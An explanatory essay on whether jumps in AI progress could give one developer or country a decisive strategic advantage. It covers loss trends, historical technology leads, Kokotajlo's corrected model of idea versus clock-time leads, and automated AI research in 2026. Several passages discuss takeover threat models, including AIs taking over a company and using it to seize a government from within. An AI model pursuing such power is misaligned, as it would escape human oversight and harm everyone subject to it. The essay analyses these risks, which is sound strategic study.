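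OpenAI's record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluator METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the speedup as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

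Part of the reason is that earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's pretraining had improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. gw did not claim to know this, but considered it the default explanation. Similarly, the Eiffel Tower looked like an enormous advance because it followed a long period of very slow progress. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, perhaps because its loss had kept falling in the years before. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be due to how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, since the sample of code was small.

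The loss changed pace in 2026, but broader measures of ability did not. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching break. Three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that using them well can improve test results without much change in loss. Earlier, capability had risen while loss stayed about the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A break in AI progress therefore appears in either 2024 or 2026, depending on the measure.

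### What a ten-year threshold can show about AI

By early December 2026, OpenAI's loss had been falling at the faster rate for about ten months. Ten months at seven times the old rate is seventy months of progress, sixty more than the old trend would have produced. That put OpenAI about five years ahead of its earlier trend, half of what AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. METR's lower and upper estimates give two and a half and seven and a half years. AI Impacts measures the step from one record to the next, and this gain came from several models, so no single step would be as large as the total.

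But ten years is a great deal of progress on this measure. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. The difference is about seven years of progress at the old rate, so AI Impacts would not have counted a discontinuity even if OpenAI had gone straight from one to the other. A ten-year jump from GPT-4 would have reached about 0.69, where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities. A hundred-year jump is impossible, because the loss would have to fall by 2.2 and it cannot go below zero.

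Epoch AI's index gives a similar result. Its top score rose by about 14 points in the eleven months to March 2026, or about 15 points a year. If the rate before the 2024 speed-up was half that, ten years of progress at that earlier rate would be about 75 points. To make a ten-year jump, one model would have to raise the top score by more than five times as much as the whole industry did in those eleven months.

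Counting in years still makes sense because people need time to prepare, and a ten-year jump takes away ten years of warning. But losing two or three years could matter just as much if the whole change takes only a few years. The lack of ten-year jumps in chess programs and image recognition is therefore weak evidence that AI progress will be gradual enough to prepare for. A one-year threshold would suit AI better, but AI Impacts recorded only discontinuities of ten years or more, so its history of bridges, ships and explosives gives no base rate for smaller ones.

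## From a jump to a lead: the argument from 2019 to 2026

People often argue from the history of technology that large jumps are rare, so rivals will stay close to the leading AI project and no project will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the 2020 study, wrote in 2019 that he had heard versions of this argument several times. AI Impacts had been more cautious the year before, suggesting that a decisive advantage "arguably" requires a large discontinuity.

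The argument depends on a jump being necessary for a decisive lead. Whether a jump is enough is a separate question, but the answer affects how much anyone should worry about jumps. Past jumps offer some evidence about whether a jump is enough.

### How long past jumps kept their owners ahead

The first atomic bomb was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives, but the United States had such weapons to itself for only four years. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested its own in August 1949.

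The United States gained less from its monopoly than the size of the jump might suggest. Japan surrendered within days of the two atomic attacks, though the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it. But the Soviet Union then tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, before it had a bomb of its own. One reason is that the United States had few bombs, only around nine in mid-1946. As late as May 1949, a committee of American officers concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Bostrom's term refers to the ability to conquer the world, whether or not anyone uses it. The United States never tried to during those four years, so the case doesn't settle whether it could have.

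The Soviet Union's lead in missiles was shorter. Its first intercontinental missile flew in August 1957, roughly 500 years ahead of the trend for weapons crossing the Atlantic. An American Atlas missile flew its full range fifteen months later. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union gained great prestige, especially when it used the same type of rocket to launch the first satellite. But it built few of these missiles, and by late 1961 the United States had more.

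The 1987 superconductor gave its discoverers almost no lead. Other laboratories were making the same ceramic within weeks, and in 1988 other groups found materials that superconducted at still higher temperatures. The 1987 Nobel Prize in physics went to two IBM researchers for an earlier ceramic superconductor.

In each case, rivals caught up far sooner than the size of the jump would suggest, because a rival doesn't have to follow the old trend. It knows the thing is possible and has usually been working from the same science. Three cases are too few to establish a typical delay. A lead can also last because nobody wants to end it, as the Great Eastern's did.

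Still, four years was a short lead in the 1940s partly because other things changed slowly. A four-year lead in AI would be enormous.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a lead without a jump

Kokotajlo based his 2019 argument on this difference in speed. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. Even so, he thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

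He started from military history. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he imagined the havoc that the Germany of 1939 would have caused in 1910. A country thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could therefore have conquered them. If progress is ten times faster, a three-year lead is equivalent. If it is a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months, is enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length.

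The thirty-year figure is shaky. One reader objected that if the Germany of 1939 had been moved to 1910, it would have run out of fuel, because the economy of the time couldn't have supplied its tanks. The reader also pointed out that the United States had roughly a thirty-year lead in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered western Europe before its supplies ran out, but he admitted he was no historian.

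Another reader noted that thirty years might be enough for a country that is already a sizeable part of the world, but not for something much smaller. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double about seventeen times to match the rest. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico with a tiny force and ruled it three years later. Cortés had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox had killed much of the population, so the example is weak evidence of what better technology can do alone. But it does show that a small group can take control of a large society without first outgrowing it.

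Kokotajlo also had to explain how one project could stay ahead when the rest of the world makes far more discoveries than it does. He argued that it could do so by hoarding its discoveries. Each project can use everything that others publish as well as whatever it keeps secret, so the project with the most secrets can use the most discoveries overall.

He thought that AI projects could keep their secrets for long enough. Spying still depends partly on people, who take years to rise through an organisation, so he didn't expect leaks to speed up as much as research. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, whereas an AI company has to guard one organisation for a few years. He also didn't expect financial pressure to make projects reveal their secrets, because investors and parent companies already supported AI projects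 that made losses.

Christiano disagreed about the economics. He replied that companies use public technology and their own secrets, but also pay to use each other's private technology, and sell their own to fund this. He argued that a project that refuses to sell has less money for computers and for other people's technology, so it falls behind those that trade. If its secrets made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over by selling its products. Fast growth increases the disadvantage of refusing to sell, because a backer who was rich when the project began may be poor by comparison a few years later.

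A company can get around this by selling access to an AI system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo also suggested that a government could tax a booming AI industry and spend the money on a secret project of its own. Christiano, whose doubts were about companies, accepted something close to this. He wrote that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time as progress sped up.

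### The mistake

While working on a reply, Kokotajlo found an error that none of his critics had noticed. He explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage. He had confused two ways to measure a lead. An idea lead is how many useful discoveries the leading project has that its rival lacks. A clock-time lead is how long the rival would need to reach the leading project's present position. They are related as follows:

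clock-time lead = idea lead ÷ ideas the rival gains per year

Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose a project needs 3,000 more ideas than its rival to dominate it. At the industrial-era pace of 100 ideas a year, that is the thirty-year lead in Kokotajlo's argument. The leading project starts 300 ideas ahead, and then AI makes everyone's research ten times faster.

| | At 100 ideas a year | At 1,000 ideas a year |
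|---|---|---|
| The leader's 300 extra ideas | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| The 3,000 extra ideas needed to dominate | 30 years | 3 years |

Kokotajlo was right that the lead needed for dominance falls from thirty years to three. But a lead of 300 ideas shrinks by the same factor, from three years to 0.3, so the leader is as far from dominance as before. He had assumed that a project that started with a three-year lead could fairly easily keep it. To stay three years ahead, the project would have to increase its lead in ideas tenfold.

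That can happen if every project hoards everything. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars speeding up on the same ramp, one entering three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, a rival that makes all its own discoveries will reach each stage three years after the leader. Once both make 1,000 discoveries a year, the leader will be 3,000 ideas ahead, which is enough to dominate.

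Now suppose the leader makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. Kokotajlo likened public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The leader's idea lead grows slightly, but its clock-time lead shrinks a lot.

With the same invented numbers, a leader that gains 1,000 ideas a year and keeps 10% of them to itself extends its lead by at most 100 ideas a year. Going from 300 extra ideas to 3,000 would therefore take at least 27 years, assuming the rival finds nothing the leader lacks. If the leader keeps 30%, it would take at least nine years. The outcome depends mainly on how much of total progress the leader makes and keeps to itself, and not on whether any single advance is a jump.

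Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that there is a strong automatic force against a decisive lead whenever many projects contribute to progress. This brought him closer to the people he had been arguing with, but it didn't support their reasoning that rivals stay close because jumps are rare. In his corrected model, rivals stay close because they share most of what they learn. If they stopped sharing, one of them could gain a decisive lead even without a jump.

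One concern he kept was that progress might be so concentrated that 30% of the important research happens in one company. He thought that share would probably be enough for a decisive advantage if the company held it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the example above, a 30% share takes nine years when research is ten times faster, but less than one year when it is a hundred times faster. His guess is therefore plausible only towards the upper end of Christiano's range.

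His other concern was that a company might take control of a government from within. He imagined the company using advanced technology for lobbying and activism, along with "some skullduggery", rather than going to war with the United States. He usually assumed that AIs had already taken over the company. Christiano's distinction between countries and companies is less reassuring if a company can gain a country's power this way.

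The model is very simple. For example, it treats all ideas as equally useful, though one project might be far ahead in a single ability that matters more than the rest. No data supports the assumption that dominance requires a fixed number of ideas. Kokotajlo said it would be a "super cool confirmation" to find that the number of years needed had fallen as discoveries became more frequent.

### Automated research in 2026

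By 2026, AI was doing more and more of the work at the companies that build it, which could raise the share of progress that one company makes by itself. GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* argues that such an explosion could turn modest leads in AI capability into decisive ones. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the GovAI paper has more than twenty authors, writing in a personal capacity, including Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

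The paper's reasoning fits Kokotajlo's corrected model. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. A company that automated their jobs could run many copies of its systems and add the equivalent of millions of researchers. If it kept the results secret, it could soon make most of the field's progress, and the public research that had kept its rivals close would matter much less. According to GovAI, even the prospect of this could provoke a conflict between countries.

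One of GovAI's proposals is that governments require automated AI research to take place in secure, isolated environments, such as networks with no internet connection. This would help to contain a dangerous system, but it could also make a lead last longer, because the leader's discoveries would be harder to steal.

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from about 1% five months earlier. The 30% that worried Kokotajlo was one company's share of the world's important research, whereas Anthropic's 26% is AI's share of the work inside one company. If every developer automated at the same rate, each could reach 100% without any of them pulling ahead. Comparing developers would require the same figure from other companies. Anthropic proposed the measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace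 of AI development inside frontier labs*, partly to show outsiders what happens inside AI developers.

There is better evidence that Anthropic has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of research, including interviews with about fifteen employees, and found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up drops to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models, which might mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its competitors. But OpenAI's progress had accelerated earlier, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up.

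METR's assessment is also evidence of hoarding. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that this feedback loop will run away. He estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest version, a loop sustains itself if each improvement leads to another at least as large. In a loop five to ten times too weak, each improvement would lead to one only a tenth to a fifth as large, so the effect would soon fade. Naam argues that ideas get harder to find and that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources.

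If Naam is right, a small lead is much less dangerous, because research may never become fast enough for a few months to be decisive. But one of the arguments in his September essay was that there were no signs of acceleration. METR found some in November, and OpenAI's pretraining loss had also begun to fall much faster. Neither finding refutes his main estimate, since even a weak loop can speed research up for a while. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the following year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Naam stressed that better data could change his conclusions.

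### How far apart the leading developers are

The gap between the top two companies sometimes looks very small. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that VP differs from VNP, a 1970s conjecture that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute certain mathematical expressions. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明*, a Chinese news article, that the proofs appeared about four hours apart and shared some ideas but differed at key steps. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's result was slightly stronger.

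The companies published four hours apart, but one of them may have had its proof for weeks and released it only when the other did. Still, OpenAI either already had a proof when Anthropic published or finished one within hours, and neither possibility suggests that it was far behind on this problem.

Theft could also close a gap very quickly, because an AI model is a set of computer files and a thief needs only enough computers to run it. With a stolen bomb design, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. One reader of Kokotajlo's original argument thought that theft might not close the gap if research was moving very fast, because a team that stole its rival's code might need months to learn to use it as well as the rival did.

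Other evidence suggests a wider gap. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, against about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A difference in scores is closer to an idea lead than to a clock-time lead, even when it looks this large.

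Past scores give a rough idea of how much time the gap represents. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%, so the top score rose by almost 39 points in thirteen months. Going from 21% to 41.3% took about seven months if the score rose by the same number of points each month, or about three if it grew by the same percentage. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model in use by October, also scored about 21%, so the gap was no larger than the one between two of Anthropic's own models. The comparison also leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer model.

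By Kokotajlo's reckoning, a lead of three to seven months would be decisive only if progress were roughly 50 to 120 times faster than in the industrial era. METR's doubling doesn't measure how close AI is to that speed, because it is relative to Anthropic's own recent past. Published scores don't measure the true gap between the two companies, because both have stronger unreleased models. Anthropic's proof about VP and VNP, for instance, came from an internal research version of Claude.

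But even a short lead matters more because the companies keep their work secret. When none of them share, a lead measured in calendar time doesn't shrink as research speeds up. Lambert (2026) didn't expect a fast takeoff, but wrote in *Lossy self-improvement* that by the start of 2026 only two or three companies had the best models and the means to build the next ones. If they learn little from each other, a lead of several months could last into a period when several months matter far more.

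The gap between countries is larger, at least in computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't give each country's total, and progress depends on more than computing power. But Christiano was willing to take this kind of lead seriously, because a major power can tax its whole economy to pay for AI research and doesn't need to sell the results. And a company that won control of a major power from within, as Kokotajlo feared, would have that country's lead over other countries even if it was only months ahead of its competitors at home.
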